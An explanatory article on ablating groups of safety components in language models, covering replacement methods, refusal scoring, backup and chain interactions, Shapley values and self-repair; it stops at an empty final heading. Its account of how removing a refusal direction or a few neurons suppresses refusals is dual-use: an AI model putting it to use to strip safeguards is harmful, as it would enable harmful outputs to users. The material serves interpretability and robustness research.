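# Interaction and redundancy when groups of safety components are ablated in language models

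## What is ablation, and why remove safety components in groups?

Ablation means switching off part of a trained neural network and measuring how the output changes. The word comes from physiology, where experimenters destroy a piece of tissue to learn what it did. Researchers ablate parts of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to find out which parts produce a given behaviour. One such behaviour is refusal, in which a model declines a request that its developers consider harmful. A component is any part that an experimenter can switch off separately, from a single weight to a whole layer.

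Because components interact, the effect of removing a group can differ considerably from the sum of its members' separate effects. Two components may be redundant, meaning that either can produce a refusal without the other, so refusals stop only when both are removed. In other cases, one component works only on the output of another, so removing it has no further effect once the other is gone. Many papers report a small set of components as the source of a model's refusals, but such a set means little if it contains only components that happened to have no substitute, or if repeating the search returns a different set.

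### The residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next. The model builds an answer one token at a time.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stack of layers as a running sum, the residual stream. The sum starts with the token's own vector, and each layer computes something from the current total and adds the result to it. The first half of a layer consists of attention heads, which work in parallel and independently to copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. The second half is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of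 thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. Since the layers communicate only through the stream, any component's output can influence any later component. In the small open models they studied, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

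Because the stream is a sum, the logits are very nearly sums too. Let c₁, c₂, … be the outputs of the components at the last position, so that the final stream is r = c₁ + c₂ + …. The logit of token t is then roughly

w · r = w · c₁ + w · c₂ + …

where w is the vector that the model uses to score t. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call each term of this sum the direct effect of its component. The formula is only approximate because the model first divides the stream by a factor proportional to its length, a step known as normalisation. A direct effect leaves out whatever a component does by way of later components. Ablation measures the total effect, the full change in the output, including self-repair, in which later parts restore some of what the removed component had added.

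Direct effects can be positive or negative, and they largely cancel out. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found that, across eighteen models, the contributions against the predicted token totalled a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. Removing a component can therefore raise a score instead of lowering it.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so they are not always the best units. Researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the stream in other units, called features. Its encoder converts a stream vector into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero for any given input. Its decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up one fixed direction per active feature, each scaled by its number. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) ablates features tied to refusal by setting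 their numbers to zero, decoding the list, and replacing the original vector with the result. The decoder never rebuilds a vector exactly, so the swap disturbs more than the chosen features. Oskin confirms that a sparse autoencoder recovers features a person can name, but he chose not to build his own method on one because he would then have two models to understand.

### Ways to switch a component off

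An experimenter who removes a component's output must replace it with something, because the later layers need a value there. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives the standard definitions. Write A(x) for the output of a component on prompt x. Zero ablation replaces A(x) with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with the average of A over a set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with A(x′), the output on another prompt x′ drawn at random. None of these replacements depends on x, so each method deletes everything the component computed about that prompt. Each method can also mislead in its own way, because the replacement value itself affects the later layers.

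Zero ablation can make an uninformative component appear vital. A head that adds the same large vector on every prompt carries no information about the prompt, but later layers were trained with that vector present and may fail without it. For this reason, *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) used mean ablation on the first-layer heads of a small transformer. The error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which suggests that the heads' outputs hardly depended on their inputs. Zeroing a head can also shrink the residual stream, so the normalisation step scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda found cases where zeroing a head that had supported the correct token raised that token's logit.

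Mean ablation removes only what varies across the prompts used to compute the average and keeps what is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. In a study of refusal, if all those prompts are harmful, the average still contains the signal that marks a prompt as harmful, and a component that carries this signal will seem irrelevant. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead averaged over harmless requests in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, a study of models that accept both images and text. Their ablation imitates what a neuron would have done if the request had looked safe.

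Resample ablation brings in information from the replacement prompt, so later layers may receive a contradictory mixture that never occurred in training. The result also depends on which replacement prompt is drawn, so *The Hydra Effect* (2023) recommends averaging the effects over many of them.

Experimenters can also remove a direction, given by a vector r of length one, from the stream x. They replace x with x − (x · r) r, which sets the part of x along r to zero and leaves everything at right angles to r unchanged. Interventions on directions can change the output through a pathway that is dormant in the intact model, giving the expected result for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues showed this for swaps of activations within a subspace, but according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Wu and colleagues have disputed how common it is in practice. The underlying problem affects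 every method described here. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes in a way that activates hidden pathways.

Li and Janson estimated how much of an ablation's measured effect comes from the replacement value. They tested GPT-2 small, an early model, on completing sentences with the right person's name, and searched for the constant replacement value that did the least damage for each component. For the median component, the best constant caused 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. The best constant deletes just as much information about the prompt as these three common methods, so most of the damage they measured on this task came from their replacement values.

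Some conclusions hold across ablation methods, as Li and Subramani's did when they repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. But the ranking of safety components can change with the method. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) switched off heads in one chat model in two ways, by flattening the pattern of attention and by shrinking the head's output. The two lists of the ten most important heads barely overlapped.

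### How researchers score refusal

Phrase matching is the oldest scoring method and needs the least computation. A program searches the answer for stock phrases such as "I cannot". Li and colleagues used a list of 17 phrases.

A second score can be computed without generating an answer. Refusals tend to open with tokens like "I" or "Sorry", and compliant answers with "Sure" or "Here". In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) average the logits of a few refusing first tokens and subtract the average for a few complying ones. The difference is the refusal gap. A positive gap predicts a refusal, and this prediction matched the generated text on 94–100% of harmful prompts across three model families. The gap is also useful for comparing a group's effect with the sum of its members' effects, which requires a scale on which adding effects makes sense. *How to use and interpret activation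 patching* (2024) explains that most effects of swapping activations add up in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold and hide them elsewhere.

In the third method, a second language model, called a judge, reads the whole answer and decides whether it is a refusal, or whether it is harmful. Researchers use these decisions to compute the harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model answers, which papers often call the attack success rate. Judges have their own biases, and Li and colleagues, who used only one judge, warn that these may shift the absolute rates, though comparisons within one model remain fair.

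The three scores can conflict on a single answer. Suppose a user asks for help with a forged doctor's note, and the model replies, "Sure, I see the problem. I cannot recommend this, but the note needs the clinic's letterhead, a date and a short diagnosis." Phrase matching counts this as a refusal because it contains "I cannot". The refusal gap is almost certainly negative, which predicts compliance, because the answer opens with "Sure". A judge of harm rates the answer harmful because it contains usable advice. If the second sentence were instead "I cannot recommend this, but your doctor can write you a real one", the judge would rate the answer harmless, and the other two scores would stay the same.

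Liu and colleagues ablated 50 neurons in a small chat model, and the refusal gap fell by 64%. On 520 harmful prompts, the form of the response changed in 80% of cases, mostly from a stock refusal to a warning that the act was illegal or unethical. Only three answers complied, each with a disclaimer, so the smaller gap mostly reflected the loss of the stock wording rather than a loss of refusal. However, on the identification dataset, the 16 prompts used to choose the neurons, the same paper reports that 12 of 14 refusals turned into compliance. A looser definition of compliance would explain the mismatch, and so might the small sample.

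Ablation can affect a model's refusal wording and its decision to refuse by different amounts, and the gap varies by model. Li and colleagues ablated safety neurons in ten models and measured the fall in refusals in two ways, with a judge and by phrase matching. The ratio of the first fall to the second ranged from 0.09 to 1.88. At the low end, the use of stock refusal phrases fell about eleven times as much as refusals did.

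Even the harmful-answer rate can be misleading. When Zhou and colleagues removed more than a few heads, the rate fell again because the model had begun to produce nonsense, which doesn't count as harmful. Studies of this kind therefore need a separate check that the model still works.

### Why researchers ablate safety components

Much of the current work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, they found one direction in the residual stream that controlled refusal. Erasing it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. This made refusal look simple, but later work has found that more than one direction is involved.

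Besides seeking that sort of explanation, researchers ablate components to audit how concentrated refusal is. If refusal depends on a handful of components, a developer has reason to worry that a modest change to the model, deliberate or not, could remove it. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that ablating between 0.2% and 3% of neurons can almost eliminate safe behaviour, then uses ablation to test a training method meant to remedy this. Four models trained with the method withstood the removal of safety neurons substantially better than the originals did. The ablation test was needed to tell whether the training had spread safe behaviour more widely.

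Ablation is also useful for maintaining models. A company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on its own data) may want to keep the weights responsible for refusal fixed. If someone has planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, engineers can try to find and remove the components that respond to it. This knowledge could also help an attacker, so Li and colleagues withheld the lists of neurons they had found.

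### From single components to groups

The simplest experiment is to remove one component at a time. Zhou and colleagues did this for all 1,024 attention heads of a chat model with 32 layers of 32 heads. Only a minority of the heads had more than a negligible effect on safety when removed.

If removing a component has a negligible effect, the component may contribute nothing, or the others may be enough without it. For example, a model might refuse whenever its refusal gap is above zero. Heads A and B each add 4 to the gap, head C adds nothing, and everything else contributes −3. The intact model has a gap of 5 and refuses. Without either A or B the gap is 1, and the model still refuses. Without both it is −3, and the model answers. An experimenter who scores behaviour and removes one head at a time will see no change for any of the three heads, and so cannot tell that A and B matter. Measuring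 the gap instead would reveal A and B in this example. But it would also fail if B were a backup component that adds its 4 only when A is absent, because removing either head alone would then leave the gap unchanged.

Some evidence suggests that real searches miss components in this way. Zhou and colleagues suspect that they misjudged some safety heads as unimportant because the heads' influence persisted after ablation. Li and colleagues ran their search three times, each time with the neurons already found switched off. The first round found only 38–78% of the final set, though some of the later finds may be due more to the fresh statistical screening in each round than to backup.

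Testing every group instead is impractical. A model with 1,024 heads has 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples. Zhou and colleagues report that their method, which scores heads without generating any text, takes 6 hours on one graphics processor. They estimated about 850 hours for methods that generate full answers. If one pass over the single heads takes 6 hours, larger groups would take the following amounts of time.

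| Heads removed together | Number of groups | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 6 hours |
| 2 | 523,776 | 128 days |
| 3 | 178,433,024 | 119 years |
| 4 | about 45.5 billion | about 30,000 years |

Testing the pairs alone with full answers would take about 50 years. Testing pairs of neurons would take even longer, because a model with 350,208 neurons has about 61 billion pairs. Researchers therefore need a rule for choosing the tiny fraction of groups they test.

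## How can we tell whether two components interact?

Two components interact if removing one changes how much damage the removal of the other does. To measure this, let v(S) be the drop in the refusal gap when an experimenter removes the set of components S from the intact model. For two components A and B, the interaction is

I(A, B) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B),

which is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Three made-up pairs show what its sign means.

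| Pair | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups | 0.2 | 0.3 | 5 | +4.5 |
| Chain | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Independent parts | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 0 |

Each backup can supply almost the whole refusal signal, so the gap collapses only when both are removed. In the chain, A detects that a request is harmful, and B uses that detection to raise the scores of refusing tokens. Removing either one prevents the detection from raising those scores, so removing the other as well doesn't reduce the gap further. The independent parts each add their own amount to the gap.

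Rearranging the formula gives I(A, B) = [v(AB) − v(B)] − v(A). The bracketed term is A's effect in a model where B is already ablated, so the interaction is the change in A's effect when B is ablated. In the backup pair, A's effect rises from 0.2 to 4.7, and in the chain it falls from 4 to 0.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports that ablating some attention heads changes the effect of others, in a task where the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. One backup head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main heads that copy the name were also ablated, an interaction of +0.26. Another head worked against the right name in the intact model (−0.36) but favoured it once the main heads were ablated (+0.24). The study also found chains, in which some heads use information about word positions from earlier heads to steer the model away from the wrong name. All 36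 pairs of a steering head and an earlier head had negative interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503.

For a larger group, the interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects. Testing pairs can miss it. If any one of three components can sustain refusal on its own, removing one or two of them does nothing, so every pair has an interaction of 0, yet removing all three ends refusal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured a group of eleven main and backup heads on the name task. Removing all eleven changed the score by 1.30, while the single effects summed to 0.67. Removing only the three main heads changed it by 0.28. The effect of removing a random set of eleven heads was roughly additive, so the excess did not come merely from removing many heads at once.

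### Conflicting names for the two signs

Some of the vocabulary comes from biology. Geneticists call two genes synthetically lethal if a cell survives the loss of either but not of both, which is the pattern of the backup pair. Biologists use the word degeneracy when structurally different parts can do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to different circuits that perform the same computation, where a circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that can carry out a task.

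The word "redundancy" is more confusing because some papers use it for the opposite sign. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of language models trained for medicine, uses the formula above but calls a negative result redundancy, on the grounds that two overlapping parts have a smaller joint effect than the sum of their separate effects. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), divides the joint effect by that sum and calls a ratio below 1 redundant.

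That usage fits experiments that add components instead of removing them. Suppose both backups are switched off. Switching on A alone restores 4.7 of the gap, switching on B alone restores 4.8, and switching on both restores 5, which is 4.5 less than the sum of the separate gains. For any pair, the interaction for additions is the interaction for removals with its sign reversed. In removal experiments, a negative interaction therefore suggests a chain, or a score that the first removal has already pushed to its limit.

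If components can stand in for one another, removing them together should have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. This changes how to read two papers that attribute a smaller joint effect to redundancy or compensation. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* reports that removing a set of heads together with a set of neurons in one medical model had an effect 1.806 smaller than the sum of their separate effects, which was about 7.6. It presents this as redundancy but warns that it is a single unreplicated measurement. *Gotta Catch them all* reports that removing six heads together had only 17–24% of the summed effect of removing each one separately, and concludes that the heads compensate for each other.

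Normalizing the interaction can also obscure it. Liu and colleagues divide its absolute value by the joint effect, which gives 0.9 for the backup pair and 1 for the chain, so two opposite structures get similar scores. Dividing by the sum of the single effects keeps the sign, but the result is unstable when that sum is near zero. The raw interaction, with its sign, is the safest number to report.

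### How the scale creates interactions

Whether two effects add up depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose a model has a refusal gap of 4, removing either A or B alone lowers the gap by 2.5, and removing both lowers it by 5. The effects then add exactly when measured by the gap. The table also gives the probability of refusing, assuming it follows the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−gap)).

| Model | Refusal gap | Probability of refusing | Refuses? |
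|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 | 98% | Yes |
| Without A | 1.5 | 82% | Yes |
| Without B | 1.5 | 82% | Yes |
| Without both | −1 | 27% | No |
| Interaction | 0 | +38 points | +1 |

In the last column, a lost refusal counts as 1. An experimenter who records only whether the model refuses would conclude that A and B back each other up, although neither behaves differently when the other is missing. A threshold can also make two components look like a chain. If each removal had caused a drop of 5 instead of 2.5, either one alone would have ended refusal and the second would have made no visible difference, giving an interaction of −1.

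Averaging over many prompts does not reliably solve the problem. Suppose the gaps for a set of harmful prompts are spread evenly between 2 and 6, and removing a component narrows each gap by 2.5. Removing one such component makes the model comply with 12.5% of the prompts, and removing two makes it comply with 75%, which is 50 percentage points more than the sum of the two separate effects. If the gaps were spread evenly between 0 and 10, the figures would be 25% and 50%, with no excess. The components are the same in both cases, so an interaction in the harmful-answer rate partly reflects the choice of prompts.

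For this reason, *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends continuous scores for exploratory work. With a yes-or-no score, one contributor among many can look like the only one that matters because it happens to carry the model over the threshold. Even when we measure the gap, the normalisation step can produce small interactions between components that never exchange information.

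### Removing parts and restoring them

An experimenter who removes one component at a time from an intact model will find chains but miss backups. In the toy cases, removing either link of the chain has an effect of 4, while removing the backups one at a time has effects of only 0.2 and 0.3.

Philosophers of causation call this difficulty overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so removing one rock at a time would suggest that neither broke it. The same could happen in a network if two neurons both drive a later component that has already reached its maximum. Mueller distinguishes this from preemption, in which one rock arrives first and the other would have hit the bottle only if the first had missed. An example of preemption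 in a network is a backup head that stays inactive until the main head is removed.

Preemption is easier to uncover than overdetermination, because an experimenter can remove the components already found and look for new ones that start to matter. With overdetermination, there may be no known component to start from. Mueller wrote in 2024 that researchers had documented preemption in large language models but not yet simultaneous overdetermination, and that the effects of parallel causes usually add up, so each cause can still be detected.

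The opposite experiment starts with both parts off and restores one at a time. Restoring either backup brings back almost all 5 points. Restoring one link of the chain does nothing, because the other link is still missing. For the independent parts, restoring one has as large an effect as removing it.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* describes how to test for interaction using saved activations from two prompts. In a study of refusal, the "clean" prompt might be a harmful request and the "corrupted" one a harmless request with similar wording. Noising is a resample ablation that copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to find which components break the behaviour when replaced. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to find which components restore it. If a component C needs both A and B (an AND gate), noising either one has an effect, but denoising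 either one alone has none. If either A or B is enough for C (an OR gate), the results are reversed.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds an ADDER gate, in which the contributions sum, and builds all three gates into a tiny transformer. Two heads each output 1, except in the ADDER case, where head B outputs 1.5. A final function m turns their sum x into the result. In the table, ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0.

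| Gate | m(x) | Intact output | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues use this to sort the connections between components in a real model. They search once by noising and once by denoising. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. To check the labels in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two connections into the same receiving component, repeating this 30 times for each receiver. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more than removing one.

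The sorted connections also matched what the heads were known to do on the name task. OR gates almost always received input from several heads with the same function, and AND gates from heads with different functions. ADDER gates contributed most to the output, consistent with Mueller's expectation that parallel causes usually add up. The OR gates may be examples of the simultaneous overdetermination that Mueller found missing from the literature, but the removal test cannot distinguish two active causes from one active cause with an inactive backup.

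Searching in both directions needs only two runs per component, or 2,048 for a model with 1,024 heads, compared with 523,776 for all pairs. But the result depends on the two searches returning lists of similar length. If the noising list is much longer, many ADDER connections are labelled AND only because the denoising list is too short to include them. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the lists match best when they contain equal numbers of connections.

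The rule that restoring saved activations (denoising) hides chains holds strictly only when the experimenter restores one link and keeps the other switched off. Otherwise, restoring the last link alone can bring the behavior back. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. On a corrupted prompt of random words, restoring the head's output does not bring back "Prize", because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output does, because the saved value already contains the result of the head's work. Denoising therefore finds the neuron but misses the head. If the neuron needed only the head's output, restoring the head would also work, because the neuron would recompute its own output from the restored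 input.

### Sharing the effect with Shapley values

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives each component a single score that takes interactions into account. Component A's Shapley value is how much the gap drops when A is removed, averaged over all possible orders of removing the components one at a time.

The backup pair can be removed in two orders. Removing A first has an effect of 0.2, and removing it after B adds 5 − 0.3 = 4.7, so A's Shapley value is the average, (0.2 + 4.7)/2 = 2.45. B's is (0.3 + 4.8)/2 = 2.55. The two values add up to 5, the full joint effect, as Shapley values always do. For any pair, each component's Shapley value is its single effect plus half of the interaction, so the two links of the chain get 4 − 2 = 2 each.

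An exact calculation needs v(S) for every group of components, which is infeasible for 1,024 heads because they form 2^1024 groups. In practice, one averages over a random sample of orders, each of which takes 1,024 removals. At the speed of the fast method that Zhou and colleagues used on single heads, one order would take 6 hours and 100 orders would take 25 days. In the toy pair, A's drop is 0.2 or 4.7 with equal probability, so an average over 100 orders would typically be off by about 0.23. Halving that error would take four times as many orders.

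Neurons are far more expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion of them in a 70-billion-parameter model that reads 1,024 tokens, because they treat the same neuron at each position as a separate component. Among the cheaper methods they tested is one that removes random sets, including each component with a small probability p, and compares the average effect of the sets that contain A with that of the sets that do not. Each run provides information about every component at once. If components interact only in pairs, A's expected score is

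v(A) + p × (the sum of A's interactions with all other components).

The Shapley value has the same form with ½ in place of p. Kramár and colleagues used probabilities of 1% and 3%. At 1%, the backup A would score 0.2 + 0.01 × 4.5 = 0.245, leaving it almost as hidden as before. These small probabilities suited their purpose of estimating single effects, and larger ones consistently did worse. A probability near one half would reflect the importance of backups, but it would measure them in a model that had lost half its components and could probably no longer write sensible text. Shapley values share this weakness because, in a random order, half of the other components on average have already been ablated before A is.

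Different structures can also produce the same Shapley value. A component with a value of 2.45 could be a backup whose removal alone does almost nothing, or an independent part that always contributes 2.45. If A backs up one component and forms a chain with another, the positive and negative interactions may cancel, leaving a Shapley value equal to the effect of removing A alone.

The interaction between two components can mix two opposite tendencies, redundancy and synergy, where synergy means that the components achieve something together that neither achieves alone. A single number would hide this mixture, so *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) splits the interaction into these two parts. Among ten GPT-2 heads tested on the name task, one type of pair was almost purely redundant (0.226 for redundancy, 0.000 for synergy) and another almost purely synergistic (0.383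 for synergy, 0.003 for redundancy). Pairs within a third group mixed the two, averaging 0.200 for synergy and 0.039 for redundancy. Three heads that had almost no effect when patched alone contributed noticeably in pairs.

### When opposite effects cancel

A group can have no effect even when its members have large individual effects. If A adds 3 to the refusal gap and B subtracts 3, then v(A) = 3, v(B) = −3 and v(AB) = 0. The interaction is also 0, because the pair's effect equals the sum of the individual effects. An experimenter who tested only the pair would wrongly conclude that neither component matters. Liu and colleagues ran into this problem when they ranked neurons by how strongly they responded to a change in the prompt, ignoring the direction of the response. Ablating the top 50 had less effect than ablating the top 10, because some of the additional neurons had the opposite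 effect.

Cancellation can also happen within a single component. Kramár and colleagues studied attribution patching, a shortcut that estimates the effect of replacing each component from two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass. The backward pass computes a gradient, which measures how steeply the score changes with each component's output. The estimate is this gradient multiplied by the change in output that the replacement would cause. It works well if the score changes roughly linearly with the output.

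Suppose that removing a component directly lowers the score by 5 points, but later components compensate and restore 4.5, for a true total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates this compensation by 10%, it predicts a recovery of 4.95 and a total effect of 0.05. The estimate is then a tenth of the true value, and the component may drop off the list of candidates. This false negative is worse than a false positive, because an experimenter can expose a false positive by ablating the candidate but won't test a component that isn't on the list.

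To reduce such errors, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. When the blocked layer carries the reaction that cancels a component's direct effect, that effect shows up in the estimate. The correction raised the estimates for three neurons in a 12-billion-parameter model whose effects had been badly underestimated. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as the cancellation explanation predicts. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect effects.

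Effects can also cancel across prompts. A component that raises the gap by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest has an average effect of 0. Kramár and colleagues found that such cancellation was frequent on the name task, and they average the absolute values of the per-prompt effects. Interactions can cancel in the same way. If two components act as backups on some prompts, with an interaction of +4.5, and as a chain on equally many others, with an interaction of −4.5, they would appear independent on average. An experimenter can avoid this mistake by computing the interaction for each prompt and looking at the spread before taking a mean.

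## How do language models compensate for a removed component?

In self-repair, a backup component may take over the removed component's function, or a component that had counteracted the removed one may have a weaker effect. The normalisation step can also raise the score even when nothing else in the model changes. Each of these makes the total effect of a removal smaller than the component's direct effect, but they have different implications for how much the component mattered.

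### Backup heads on the name task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) reported the first well-documented case of compensation in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", so they scored the model by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The score averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences.

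Three heads in the later layers had large positive direct effects on the score. The researchers called them name mover heads because each attends mostly to the correct name and raises the logit of whatever name it attends to. When the researchers removed all three at once by mean ablation, using averages from sentences with three unrelated names, the score fell by only 5%.

To find out why, they repeated the search for direct effects with the name movers switched off. Other heads now raised the right name's score, and they called the eight strongest "backup name mover heads". Only four of these behaved much like name movers in the intact model. Two others attended equally to both names, one attended mostly to the first mention of the wrong name, and one seemed to track the subject of each clause.

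An explanation of a behaviour can easily omit backup heads. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without them, and on its own it came within 0.1 of the full model's score. But when they removed whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model, the model kept much more of its score than the circuit did. A set of components can therefore be sufficient to reproduce a behaviour without including those that would sustain it after damage. In principle, a model could even contain two complete circuits for one task.

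### The Hydra effect in whole layers

*The Hydra Effect*, a paper from Google DeepMind, looked for the same behaviour in a much larger model, a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers ablated every attention and MLP layer, one at a time, while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each ablation, they replaced the layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts.

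The researchers expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, because the removal also deprives later layers of their input. On most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. To find out why, they measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 add much more to the predicted token's logit, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP layers that had been lowering that logit also lowered it less. The researchers named the compensation by later attention layers the Hydra effect.

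Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits. Attention layers contributed more of the response to early ablations. When the researchers ablated layer 23, almost all of the response came from a weaker opposing effect in the MLP layers.

A toy model from the paper shows why the two responses look alike in the output. One component contributes x and a later one responds with f, so the output is y = x + f. If the later component erases the first one's contribution, then f = −x and the output is 0 whether or not x is present. If the later component is a backup, f is 0 while x is intact and takes x's usual value once x is removed. Ablating the first component therefore leaves the output unchanged in both cases, even though the backed-up component was contributing to the output and the erased one had no net effect.

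### Measuring the self-repair of single heads

Rushing and Nanda compute self-repair from two changes that follow an ablation. The first, Δlogit, is the change in the logit of the correct next token. The second, ΔDE, is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect on that token. If nothing later in the model reacted, the two would be equal, so

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE.

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. After resample ablation, the replacement output usually adds almost nothing to that token, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the direct effect. If the logit falls by 0.8, the self-repair is −0.3, which means the removal also disrupted later components. If the logit rises by 0.1, the self-repair is 0.6, which is more than the head originally contributed.

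Rushing and Nanda found that the language models they tested partly repaired the loss of many attention heads in their later layers. They ablated every head of Pythia-1B separately and measured the effects on a million tokens of its training text, whereas earlier studies had used narrow tasks or removed entire layers. They ran similar tests on other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Since a head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, they averaged its self-repair over the 2% of tokens where that effect was greatest.

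These figures are averages, and the amount of repair varies widely from token to token. Across 5,000 tokens in a smaller Pythia model, the repair for a single head ranged from almost nothing to more than the head's whole direct effect. For one head with large direct effects, the size of the direct effect on a token did not predict how much the logit would fall when the head was removed.

Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair does limited harm to the search for circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out after losing much of their measured effect. Repair is more likely to mislead the search about components near the cut-off, because the model may compensate for the loss of one and not another. The risk is also greater on narrow sets of prompts, where repair can be complete.

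### How normalisation restores part of a score

Some of this repair involves no other component. Let S be the normalisation factor, which is proportional to the length of the final stream r. The logit of a token with scoring vector w is then

logit = (w · r) / S.

Now ablate a head in the last layer and suppose that no other component responds. The head's output changes by d, so the stream becomes r + d and the factor becomes S′. The new logit is

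w · (r + d) / S′ = (S/S′) × (w · r)/S + (S/S′) × (w · d)/S.

Here (w · r)/S is the original logit, and (w · d)/S is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original factor. Subtracting the original logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

The first term rescales what the other components contributed, and the second rescales the loss. Removing a head whose output aligns with the rest of the model's usually shortens the stream, so S′ is smaller than S and the ratio S/S′ is above 1. With a logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a head whose direct effect is 0.5, the first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The net loss is 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in length offsets more than half of the loss.

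A difference between two logits benefits much less, because the same factor multiplies both. The same formula applies with the gap in place of the logit, for example when the head adds 0.5 to a refusal gap of 5.

| Ratio S/S′ | Change in a logit of 15 | Change in a gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1.02 | −0.21 | −0.41 |
| 1.05 | +0.225 | −0.275 |

At a ratio of 1.05, the single logit ends up higher than before the ablation, so normalisation alone can overcompensate. The final rescaling multiplies the gap by a positive number, so it cannot turn a negative gap positive and restore a refusal. It can still make a safety component look less important when importance is measured in logits.

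Rushing and Nanda isolated repair by the final normalisation using heads in the last layer of Pythia-160M. Each layer of this model runs its attention heads and MLP in parallel, so only the final normalisation can respond when a last-layer head is removed. The amount of repair depended on the type of ablation. For one head, on the tokens where it had the most direct effect, the ratio was above 1 in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. This kind of repair is therefore partly an artefact of the replacement value. Holding the normalisation factor at its original value during the ablated run excludes it, and any repair that remains must come from later heads and neurons.

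Rushing and Nanda's summary attributes possibly 30% of self-repair to normalisation, but they measured a different quantity. They divided the repair due to normalisation by the head's direct effect on each token, set negative results to 0% and those above 100% to 100%, and then averaged. These limits greatly affect the average. If three tokens gave −50%, 20% and 400%, the plain average would be 123% and the limited one 40%. Rushing and Nanda present the 30% as a sign that the mechanism is substantial rather than as a precise estimate.

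### Erasure neurons and copy suppression

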